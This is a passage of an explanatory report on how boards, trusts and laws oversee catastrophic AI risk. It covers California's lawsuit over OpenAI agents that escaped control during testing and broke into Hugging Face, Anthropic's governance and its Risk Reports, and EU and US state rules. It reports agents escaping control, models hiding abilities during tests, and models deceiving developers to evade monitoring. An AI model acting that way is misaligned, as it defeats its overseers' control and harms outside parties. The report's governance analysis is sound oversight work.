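Although the three employees knew the company well, they addressed their letter to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council alike as responsible for overseeing safety. They may have wanted as many readers as possible, but any of the three bodies could reasonably have expected another to reply. The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety assessors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and protect open discussion with outside researchers. OpenAI acted on the first request in November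 by announcing the embedded assessments.

### California's lawsuit

On November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The state still has to prove these claims.

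OpenAI disputes the main argument of the case and part of its factual account. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), a company spokesperson said the suit seemed to single OpenAI out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, and pointed to the reports and safeguards it had produced since July. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. OpenAI says instead that its own alert on July 19 started the inquiry, and that it then contacted Hugging Face.

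According to Xinhua, the state claims that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. Of the allegations, this one bears most on the SSC. The two figures may rest on different definitions. If they don't, it matters a great deal which one the SSC had seen, since Wells Fargo's risk committee once drew the wrong conclusion from a figure that left out most of the cases. A committee that received 80 separate reports could have trouble spotting the serious ones unless someone had sorted them by severity.

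The fines could be small. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so if a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants would together owe $400,000. A court might count very differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. A court order on how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the fines, and the evidence might too. Bonta's office negotiated the SSC's powers in 2025, and because the foundation is a defendant, the state can probably demand the committee's minutes for May and June.

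## Anthropic's division of oversight among management, board and trust

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a single board of directors. An outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), can elect most of its directors, and the trustees own no shares in the company. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and one other member of staff usually make the decisions about catastrophic risk, and the board and the trust normally hear about them afterwards. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, can block a release.

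Public investors now have a stake in how well this division of oversight works. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. The next day, Anthropic (2026) reported that the offering came to 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $94 billion.

### Who elects the directors

The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, describes five classes of stock.

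| Class | Who holds it | What the holders vote on |
|---|---|---|
| T | The LTBT | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
| F | A company whose members are the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes, including the election of the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
| A | Public investors and others | General matters, with one vote per share |
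| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Almost nothing |

On a full board of seven, the trust fills four seats and the founders' votes decide the other three, as Stokel-Walker explains. The trust's majority depends on filling all four. Trust-appointed directors became a majority when Vas Narasimhan joined the board, according to Anthropic. But by early October, the board had three directors elected by the trust, three elected by stockholders and one empty trust seat, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Under the certificate of incorporation then in force, the chief executive broke ties, so Amodei had the deciding vote on the board that supervises him.

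The charter Anthropic proposed for the listing also required additional approval for one seat, according to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*. If that approval were withheld, the trust could again be left with three of six directors.

Like OpenAI's business, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose is to develop AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Unlike the invented company's committees, Anthropic's directors must consider harm to outsiders, though they can decide how much weight to give it.

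### The safety and risk committee

Sharma, citing the prospectus, reports that Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee that helps oversee the safety and security of the company's models. Before each release, a staff group called the Frontier Red Team studies whether the model could help cyberattackers. Anthropic then decides case by case whether to release the model, delay it, restrict access or keep it from general use. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit requirement that the board make such decisions.

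The *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic's main rules on catastrophic risk, refers only to the board as a whole and gives the committee no role of its own. This matters most for cyberattacks, because the policy sets no threshold for them, though it does for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend) and the automation of research. Mowshowitz reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 report on these risks in *Anthropic Risk Report* and called it odd to leave cyber risks out of the core dangers.

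The trust's guaranteed briefings cover the risks in those reports. Trustees could therefore hear a lot about biological weapons while only the safety and risk committee hears regularly about hacking. Directors could easily pass this information on to the trustees, but the policy doesn't require them to.

The boundary between the safety and risk committee and the audit committee would matter if someone stole a model. Audit committees normally consider what a theft costs the company and what the company must tell investors. The safety and risk committee would need to ask what the thief could do with the model, which might affect the public far more than the company.

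### How a Risk Report gets approved

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on July 8. It requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover all released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports.

Specialists at Anthropic assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues check it for weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then receive the draft and the comments. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any resulting plans to develop or deploy models can go ahead. They promptly send the board and the trust their decision, the report and the internal comments.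 The comments may be the most useful part, because they let directors see objections that management rejected.

At least 200 employees receive the full report, and the public receives a redacted version. The report published on August 14 described Anthropic's models as of July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe posed by misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an internal system, Model 2, that it didn't plan to release.

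Another disclosure was that filters meant to stop models from helping anyone make a biological weapon had not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic issued its first Risk Report during that period, in February 2026. Directors can't learn about a missing safeguard from a report, however careful, if its drafters believe the safeguard is working.

The RSO approves decisions about models, interprets the scaling policy, checks major contracts against it and receives complaints that Anthropic has broken it, jobs that a bank would probably separate. The policy doesn't give the RSO a direct line to a board committee, which a large American bank's chief risk officer must have. It also has no rule for disagreements between the RSO and Amodei.

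### Where duties overlap

Anthropic gives several bodies a part in the same decisions.

| Matter | Management | Board | LTBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Risk Report | Amodei and the RSO decide | Hears afterwards | Hears afterwards |
| Risk Report that relies heavily on the risks from other developers' models | Amodei and the RSO approve | Must approve | Must approve |
| Whether the public version is "significantly redacted" | Amodei or the RSO can declare it | Can declare it | Can declare it |
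| Outside reviewers | Chooses them | Gives advice | Must approve |
| Complaints of noncompliance | The RSO or another executive receives them | Gets quarterly updates, and prompt notice of serious confirmed cases | No stated role |
| Changes to the policy | Amodei and the RSO propose | Must approve | Gives advice |

Most of this overlap is useful. If Amodei thinks the public has enough information and the trust disagrees, the trust's judgment is enough to classify the report as significantly redacted. Walker wanted this sort of redundancy on bank boards. But the classification requires an outside review only if the report also covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research, and Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed it. Since April 2026, however, the trust has been able to request an outside review of any report.

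Staff can complain to the RSO or to at least one executive who doesn't report to the RSO. The quarterly updates to the board include complaints that the company couldn't confirm, so directors should be able to notice the kind of pattern that nobody at Wells Fargo compiled. At least one director must receive any complaint about the RSO. The policy has no similar rule for complaints about the chief executive, although he and the RSO make the most important decisions together.

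### If the board and the trust disagree

The board and the trust must both approve a Risk Report when the decision to go ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little danger because other developers' models would pose much of it anyway. Either body can refuse, and the policy has no tiebreaker. It's unclear what a refusal would stop, because Risk Reports cover models already in use and the policy doesn't require Anthropic to withdraw them if either body rejects the report.

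The need for approval also depends on how management argues its case. If Amodei and the RSO conclude that a model's risk is low in absolute terms, they can proceed on their own. If they call the risk high but argue that rivals would impose it regardless, they need both approvals. Mowshowitz notes that the August report discussed both kinds of risk, so somebody has to judge how much the case depends on each. This gives even honest managers a reason to prefer the argument that doesn't require anyone else's approval.

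Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. Under the scaling policy, the trust's only direct way to do this is to reject marginal-risk reports or the choice of outside reviewers.

In an ordinary case, the full board can overrule Amodei. The trust can question directors, ask for an outside review or replace the directors it elected. Replacing directors is a drastic response to one bad decision, so trustees would probably tolerate several bad decisions before doing it.

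### Hearing about a decision afterwards

Telling directors after a decision gives them some oversight, because they can reverse it and managers may take more care if they know directors will read their reasons. This works best when Anthropic can undo the decision. It can withdraw a model from customers, but it can't get back a stolen copy or easily repair research that a misaligned model has sabotaged. Walker wanted banks to delay a product if directors were undecided, whereas in Anthropic's ordinary process the decision stands if the board is undecided.

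Time is especially short for models that only Anthropic's staff use. The company has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that such a model poses significantly greater risks than those it has publicly analyzed. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face 46 days after first getting onto the internet, so a process that starts only when someone recognizes the danger could easily finish too late.

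Early briefings are the best answer to this problem, because a trustee who hears about a worrying test result before Amodei decides can still influence the decision. Since April the policy has required Anthropic to brief the trust regularly on model training, tests and safeguards, but it doesn't specify how often or require a briefing before a major release. Cory Weinberg, a business reporter, wrote before the listing that trustees often attended board meetings and advised on safety and policy.

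### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic's models now do much of the work of developing their successors. If this makes progress much faster, every other risk could arrive sooner, and people could have less time to test each model. The scaling policy therefore has a threshold for automated research. Anthropic would reach it if its models became able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the company were to "observe or expect" that AI's capabilities are improving twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI.

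Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and better methods normally make training nine times as effective each year, doubled progress would make it 81 times as effective in one year (nine times nine), rather than 18. The rate must be double the fastest sustained pace Anthropic reached before AI contributed much. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and progress must seem likely to speed up further.

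Anthropic revised this threshold in the July version, a week before the date the August report covered. The company would no longer cross it if progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway acceleration, which a steady pace doesn't suggest. That argument is reasonable, but management proposed the change shortly before it had to report the result, and Silicon Valley Bank showed why directors should look closely at such changes. The policy required the board to approve this one after consulting the trust.

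### METR and the August report

METR, the research organization that also investigated the Hugging Face attack, had already reviewed part of Anthropic's first Risk Report. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. When METR published the review in May, it expected Anthropic to change the report in response.

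In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought the overall speed-up could plausibly be greater than two. The public statement matched the central estimate but left out much of this uncertainty.

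| Date in 2026 | Development |
|---|---|
| July 15 | Date the August report covers |
| August 14 | Anthropic tells the public that the speed-up is below a factor of 2 |
| November 5 | METR calculates 1.97 from figures in the private report |
| November 9 | Anthropic judges that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has not met the threshold |
| November 10 | Anthropic tells investors that the company has met it |

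In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR also thought the public report understated the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July 15. METR's criticism is therefore that Anthropic made a close call look clearer than it was, not that it hid a known breach.

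If Amodei and the RSO followed the policy, the board and the trust received the private report. They would then have had the important number, which Wells Fargo's directors lacked, and could have asked why the public version was less open about the doubt. The trust could also have requested an outside review, but Mowshowitz observed that it hadn't when the report came out. METR's work went ahead without such a request.

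METR's wider study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), used extensive internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times, and it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. At double the earlier speed, Anthropic would make as much progress in the six months that may pass between Risk Reports as it used to make in a year.

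METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. That concern is legitimate, since publishing methods for speeding up AI research could increase the risk. But the redactions mean that outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment, while directors and trustees can ask to see the evidence. Anthropic had even more control over an October review of the report's section on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and they didn't change their conclusions. Under the scaling policy's full review process, Anthropic can stop reviewers from publishing confidential information but not criticism.

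### The November 10 filing

Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic amended its prospectus to tell investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen from current ones. The amendment is therefore compatible with its judgment of Mythos 5.2 the day before. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

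Acting on a forecast makes sense here because evidence of faster progress arrives after the research that produced it. Anthropic admitted in an earlier amendment that it had failed to recognize a significant acceleration until afterwards. If the company had crossed the threshold by July 15, as METR thought plausible, it took almost four months to declare it. Even with good reporting lines, a board committee can't learn from managers what the managers don't yet know.

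The scaling policy is oddly vague about who decides that the threshold has been met. The threshold counts as met if "we determine" that it is, with no person or body named. The RSO interprets the policy and so probably has a large say, but neither the board nor the trust has to approve the decision. Anthropic announced the decision in one sentence of its prospectus. That sentence concerned both the audit committee, since such committees normally oversee what companies tell investors, and the safety and risk committee, which would be the natural place to question the forecasts.

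Meeting the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to pause. The company plans ambitious security research, closer monitoring of its internal AI development, systematic tests of its models' behavior and outside review of its Risk Reports. Its promise to delay models covers only limited circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over every competitor in building models past the threshold.

It is also somewhat unclear when full outside review becomes compulsory. The rule applies when a significantly redacted report covers a *model* that has crossed the threshold, but Anthropic has declared that the *company* has met the threshold and that its newest model hasn't. The difference may not matter in practice, because Anthropic's plans for the threshold include outside review anyway. Trustees could still settle the question by requesting a full review of the next report.

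Directors will also have trouble treating the threshold purely as a warning. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the prospectus, the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to rivals if it can't. Passing the threshold is therefore a commercial success as well as a sign of danger.

### Trustees without shares

The strongest argument for the trust is that its members don't profit from a release. According to Anthropic, trustees hold no equity, are independent of management and investors, and are paid only for their time and service. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. Weinberg put their pay at hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. That might make a trustee reluctant to lose the post, but the pay doesn't rise with the share price.

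*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, describes it as a way to give experts in AI and ethics a growing say over the board. Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 crisis, has since joined the trust. Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, has also joined, according to Kahn's *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026). Both should be comfortable questioning uncertain estimates, and Bernanke has seen what happens when an industry's risk models fail.

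Critics doubt that the trustees know enough about AI. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists AI safety first among their areas of expertise, but Mowshowitz thinks the trust still looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. When a model may be hiding its abilities during a test, a generalist might accept a result that a specialist would question. The trust can partly make up for gaps in its expertise by approving good outside reviewers and using them often.

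Frazier called relying on five people "a gamble of sorts" on their character. The founders were involved in choosing the first trustees, which he thought could help preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

### Who can overrule the trust

A more basic objection concerns the founders' power. The 2024 essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule or even abolish the trust, under terms that were then secret. In June 2026, Fortune described an academic paper that called this a "kill switch" for a supermajority of investors and gave it as a reason to prefer Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's. Investors may well see it as protection against trustees who ruin the company, but people who want the trust to protect the public have the opposite interest.

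Anthropic has since filed the trust agreement. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and that the trust will run the company only once enough founders leave. Employees could be a check on the founders, since many joined because they care about safety. But many also own shares, and in 2023 OpenAI's employees revolted against the directors who had fired Altman.

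Outside shareholders will find it hard to enforce the trust's terms. Sharma reports that an investor or group can sue only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep that stake throughout the case. At the $965 billion valuation from Anthropic's fundraising in May, 10% of the whole company would be worth $96.5 billion, slightly more than the whole public offering. The stake would probably cost less than that, because the 10% is calculated without some shares.

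The trustees, Anthropic and the founders' company can also enforce the agreement. If Anthropic and its founders broke it, the trustees might be the only ones in a position to sue.

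## Laws and proposals that would name who is responsible

OpenAI and Anthropic largely chose for themselves who would oversee catastrophic risk, although two attorneys general influenced OpenAI's choice. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois now have rules about how AI developers manage such risks. Unlike American law for large banks, none of these rules requires a particular board committee. The EU comes closest, with a voluntary code that treats a committee as one good way to comply.

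### Four responsibilities in the EU's code

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission describes as a voluntary tool for meeting the act's duties. Developers can therefore also show compliance in other ways. The code's Safety and Security chapter deals with "systemic risk", roughly the danger of large-scale harm to the public. The drafting group's leaders assumed the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

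Commitment 8 of the chapter splits the work into four responsibilities. The full text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it in the code's model arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces risk | A specific board committee, such as risk or audit, or one or more other independent bodies |
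| Ownership | Managing the risk and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with the risk work and checking it | An executive who doesn't run research or products, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Telling the board or other independent body whether the risk work is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help as appropriate |

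A developer that adopts this arrangement counts as meeting the requirement, but other arrangements can meet it too. For example, a board could probably leave oversight with all its directors. The code uses "ownership" for the executives' role, so a risk could have an owner in that sense even if nobody on the board was responsible for overseeing it.

The code is looser than the American bank rule. A large bank's risk committee must work only on risk, while the code allows oversight by an audit committee that already has a full agenda. The code also allows several independent bodies to share oversight without requiring one of them to judge the whole risk, so a company could follow Commitment 8 and still have a boundary gap. Commitment 8 also doesn't give the overseers power to stop a model.

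The code goes further on information. The board and senior executives must oversee whether the people responsible for risk have enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. The code's examples of a healthy risk culture include anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns. Boeing's directors could have learned from such a survey that employees doubted that the company's reporting portal was anonymous.

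Developers must also explain individual decisions. Under Measure 7.2 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a developer reports why it considers a model's risks acceptable, what would undermine that judgment and how it decided to proceed. The report goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If the developer reports honestly, officials should learn whether a board committee took part in the decision. The public still doesn't know whether one did for OpenAI's Astra. But the report is due only when a developer puts a model on the market, so there may be no report on a model it never releases.

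According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could begin enforcing the act's rules for these models on August 2, 2026. The experts who led the drafting thought the regulator, the AI Office, needed many more staff. They also complained that it was "nobody's job" there to follow frontier AI developments and work out what they meant for the office.

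### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

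New York and Illinois have adopted the same definition. In all three states, the main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train.

The definition covers the kind of harm that the invented company's committees left out. If its accident were a cyberattack by an unsupervised model, and most of the $50 billion were property damage, the damage would be about 50 times the threshold. The company's own $500 million loss wouldn't reach the threshold, and a fall in its share price doesn't count.

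SB 53 requires each large developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the developer's "internal governance practices", but the bill doesn't specify what they should be. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage these risks. A developer could name a board committee, or describe a process that ends with the chief executive.

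Illinois passed its law, SB 315, in July 2026. The comparison below draws partly on Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits due from 2028 |
| Governance | Framework describes it | Framework describes it "in detail" | Framework describes it and outside auditors assess it |
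| Risks from internal use | Summary to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts |
| Deadline for reporting critical incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
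| Board committee required | No | No | No |

A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Models that stay inside the company

All three laws cover internal deployment, which many board charters do not. California and New York require the framework to address the decision to use a model "extensively internally" and the risk that a model might get around the company's oversight. These requirements could prompt a developer to ask who approves that use.

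California's SB 53 requires developers to send summaries of their internal risks to the state's emergency services office, which keeps them confidential. The law doesn't require developers to show the same summaries to their directors, so the office could read an assessment that no board committee had seen.

SB 53 requires large developers to let staff who work on critical safety risks report dangers anonymously. At least once a quarter, the company must send these reports and its responses to its officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. A rule like this might have brought Wells Fargo's directors the 2004 warning that employees couldn't meet their sales goals without cheating. But it would be too slow for an emergency, because a complaint could take about 90 days to reach directors.

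The rules on critical incidents are faster but narrower. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developers to escape monitoring counts only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Much worrying behavior inside a company would fit neither category.

### The senior staff New York left out

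The version of the RAISE Act that New York legislators first passed required each large developer's safety protocol to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance" (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). The governor signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators, and signed the amendment containing them on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment replaced the duty to designate senior personnel with a published framework on California's model.

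The amended text from the New York State Senate (2026) still requires three names, but these are contacts who answer the state's inquiries, which is a much smaller job than being responsible for the risk.

The original act was stronger in other ways. It prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations. It also covered incidents in which a model acted without a user's request or safety controls failed critically, if the incident showed an increased risk of critical harm. That might well have included the Hugging Face break-in. But the senior staff would have been responsible for compliance, and a company can comply with a law without anyone on its board judging whether a model is too dangerous.

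New York could probably still ask large developers which directors receive their risk assessments, because the office that registers developers may consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. That office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* reported in November 2026 that the state had opened registration for large developers and that the attorney general was setting up an enforcement team.

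Congress could override much of this. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a June draft that would suspend state laws on AI development. As of September 1, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). All three state laws would let developers meet some duties by following equivalent federal standards, if any are adopted.

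The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the states' approach, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The bank research supports this a little, since economists found no good evidence that requiring risk committees made banks safer. But a law could require every developer to disclose which body of directors oversees catastrophic risk and what that body has the power to stop, while letting the company choose the body. This would still be a transparency rule, and boards would find it much harder to leave those matters undecided.

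### One risk committee

A board that wants to answer it has four basic designs to choose from, and can combine them.

| Design | Coverage gap | Boundary gap | Information gap | Authority gap | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One risk committee | Closed if the charter includes harm to outsiders | Closed | Little help | Closed only if the charter grants power to act | Workload, and one place to fail |
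| Separate committees with shared members or joint meetings | Little help | Narrowed | Some help | No help | Overloaded directors |
| Lead committee with named contributors | Closed if someone must estimate harm to outsiders | Closed | Some help | Closed only if the charter grants power to act | Coordination |
| Decisions reserved to the full board | Closed for the listed decisions | Closed for the listed decisions | Little help | Closed | Speed and expertise |

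A single risk committee at the hypothetical company would add the $2 million and $3 million expected losses, see that the total exceeded the $4 million limit, and tell the full board. It would find the other $500 million of expected yearly harm only if its charter required it to consider harm outside the company.

The committee would also have a great deal to do. Its members would need to understand hacking tests, lawsuits and much else, or know when to call in someone who does. If the committee missed a danger, no other directors would be looking for it.

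How much that matters depends on why committees miss things. If one committee has an 80% chance of noticing a particular danger, adding a second with the same chance, working independently, cuts the risk that both miss it from 20% to 4%. But if half of the first committee's misses happen because staff never tell any director, the second committee can't help in those cases, and the risk falls only to about 11%. When poor information is the main problem, as it was at Wells Fargo and Boeing, a board loses less than it might expect by relying on one committee.

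### Shared members and joint meetings

A board can keep its committees separate and put some directors on more than one. At the invented company, a director on both the technology and compliance committees could add up the two losses, and so could the two committees in a joint meeting. But nobody would count the harm to outsiders, because neither committee has that job.

Wells Fargo and Silicon Valley Bank both relied on directors who sat on more than one committee to carry information between them, but these directors could pass on only what their own committees knew. At Wells Fargo, none of them knew how many employees had been dismissed.

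Research on overlapping committee membership finds both benefits and drawbacks. *The Costs of Intense Board Monitoring* (Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2011) examined large listed American companies where most of the independent directors sat on at least two of the three main monitoring committees (audit, compensation, and nominating and governance). These boards were quicker to replace a chief executive after poor results, and their companies had less excess executive pay and less earnings manipulation. But the companies also made worse acquisitions and innovated less, which the researchers attributed to weaker advice from directors and more short-term thinking by managers.

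The study can't show how such boards would handle a dangerous model, but it suggests that directors with heavy monitoring duties are better at checking managers' work than at thinking about the company's future. Overseeing advanced AI requires a lot of both. Occasional joint meetings about risks that cross committee boundaries would take less of directors' time than permanently seating them on two committees. These meetings would also depend less on one person than OpenAI's arrangement does, in which Zico Kolter has to attend the company's committee meetings to notice an overlap.

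### A lead committee

Under another design, one committee is responsible for the whole risk and the others must do specific work for it. The invented company could put its technology committee in charge. The compliance committee would estimate penalties, and the ethics committee would estimate harm to outsiders. The technology committee would then report a total of $505 million a year to the board. If the ethics committee sent nothing, the technology committee would notice the missing estimate, whereas nobody was expecting one under the old arrangement.

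This looks like the best of the four for many AI developers, because it keeps specialists involved while ensuring that someone assesses the total risk. It takes work to run, since contributors may give little thought to a question that belongs to another committee, and the lead committee may accept figures it can't check. It also needs a single lead committee. Schuett advises against splitting responsibility for AI risk between two or more executives, mainly because this can dilute it, and the same probably applies to committees.

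### Decisions for the full board

A board can also keep some decisions for itself, such as whether to release a model that reaches a critical level of danger. At an ordinary company this closes the authority gap, since the board can overrule every executive.

The invented company's $4 million rule already reserved large risks for its full board, but the rule failed because the loss was split. A list of events that require board approval would work better than a dollar threshold. If the board had been required to approve the use of any system that could seriously harm outsiders, the accident risk would have reached it whatever the committees calculated. Managers would still have to recognize such a system, and the board would still need somebody to produce the $50 billion estimate.

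The wording of a voting requirement matters because managers may be able to avoid the vote by how they describe a decision, as Anthropic's rule on marginal risk allows. Directors also have to keep overseeing a plan after they approve it. Boeing's directors voted on the plan for the 737 MAX and then gave the chief executive full authority over it.

Full boards can be slow, too, as Boeing's was after the first crash, and most directors won't be AI experts. A developer that chooses this design should probably let one committee chair, or the staff on duty, pause a model until the board can meet.

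### Three lines of staff

The four designs do little about the information gap, which mostly starts below the board. The best-known attempt to fix it is the three lines model, common in finance, which Schuett applied to AI companies in 2022.

The first line is the people who do the work. At an AI developer, these are the researchers and product managers, who also manage the risks of their own models. The second line is the risk and compliance staff, who advise and challenge the researchers. The third line is the internal auditors, who check everyone else's work and report to the board. Three of the EU code's four responsibilities closely match these lines, and the fourth is oversight by the board.

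Schuett thinks big technology companies should expand their existing risk teams to cover AI, because a new team just for AI could make it unclear who is responsible. The big companies already have internal auditors, but these auditors tend to neglect AI's risks to society. Smaller research companies usually have to create the audit role.

His later paper on internal audit explains how auditors could help a board that relies on executives for information. A chief auditor tells directors how far to trust the chief risk officer's report on the size of a risk. At Silicon Valley Bank, a good auditor could have told directors that the bank got back under its interest-rate limit by changing an assumption.

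Schuett suggests that auditors at an AI developer could ask which dangerous abilities nobody has tested for and whether laboratory results predict what a model does in the real world. They could sit in when staff discuss test results, since the people who build a model often also test it and may play down bad news. They could check whether the company follows its own safety framework, since a pause is expensive and staff therefore have a strong incentive to find their safeguards adequate. They could also receive reports from whistleblowers.

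An auditor wouldn't need to be an AI researcher to do some of these checks, such as asking whether a safeguard was switched on. For example, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons didn't run on contractors' chats for almost a year.

There is little evidence that the three lines model reduces risk, and Schuett found no high-quality studies of the question. The evidence for internal audit alone is somewhat better but still limited. In one survey he cites, 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany compared audited and unaudited units of the same company. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater fall in risk, but they may simply have felt safer after being audited.

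### When assurance replaces challenge

Critics say the three lines create a false sense of security. Risk staff may not realize that they see only what the operating staff choose to show them, and they often lack the expertise to challenge it. Auditors may lack it too. Wells Fargo had all three lines, and its auditors still rated its controls on sales misconduct as effective. Directors who read that rating had less reason to worry than if there had been no audit.

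Schuett acknowledges these shortcomings but doesn't think they are reason enough to reject the model, and argues that its success depends mostly on how a company implements it. That's plausible, but it makes the model hard to test, because its defenders can blame any failure on poor implementation.

Adding more checks can make oversight worse. Directors who hear separately from compliance staff, quality control, internal auditors and outside auditors can develop what researchers call "assurance fatigue", and they can miss a danger that none of the reports covers. The usual remedy is "combined assurance", in which one group, normally internal audit, coordinates the checks and gives the board a single overall report. OpenAI may soon need something like this, with four outside organizations assessing its models from inside the company in addition to its own safety and security teams.

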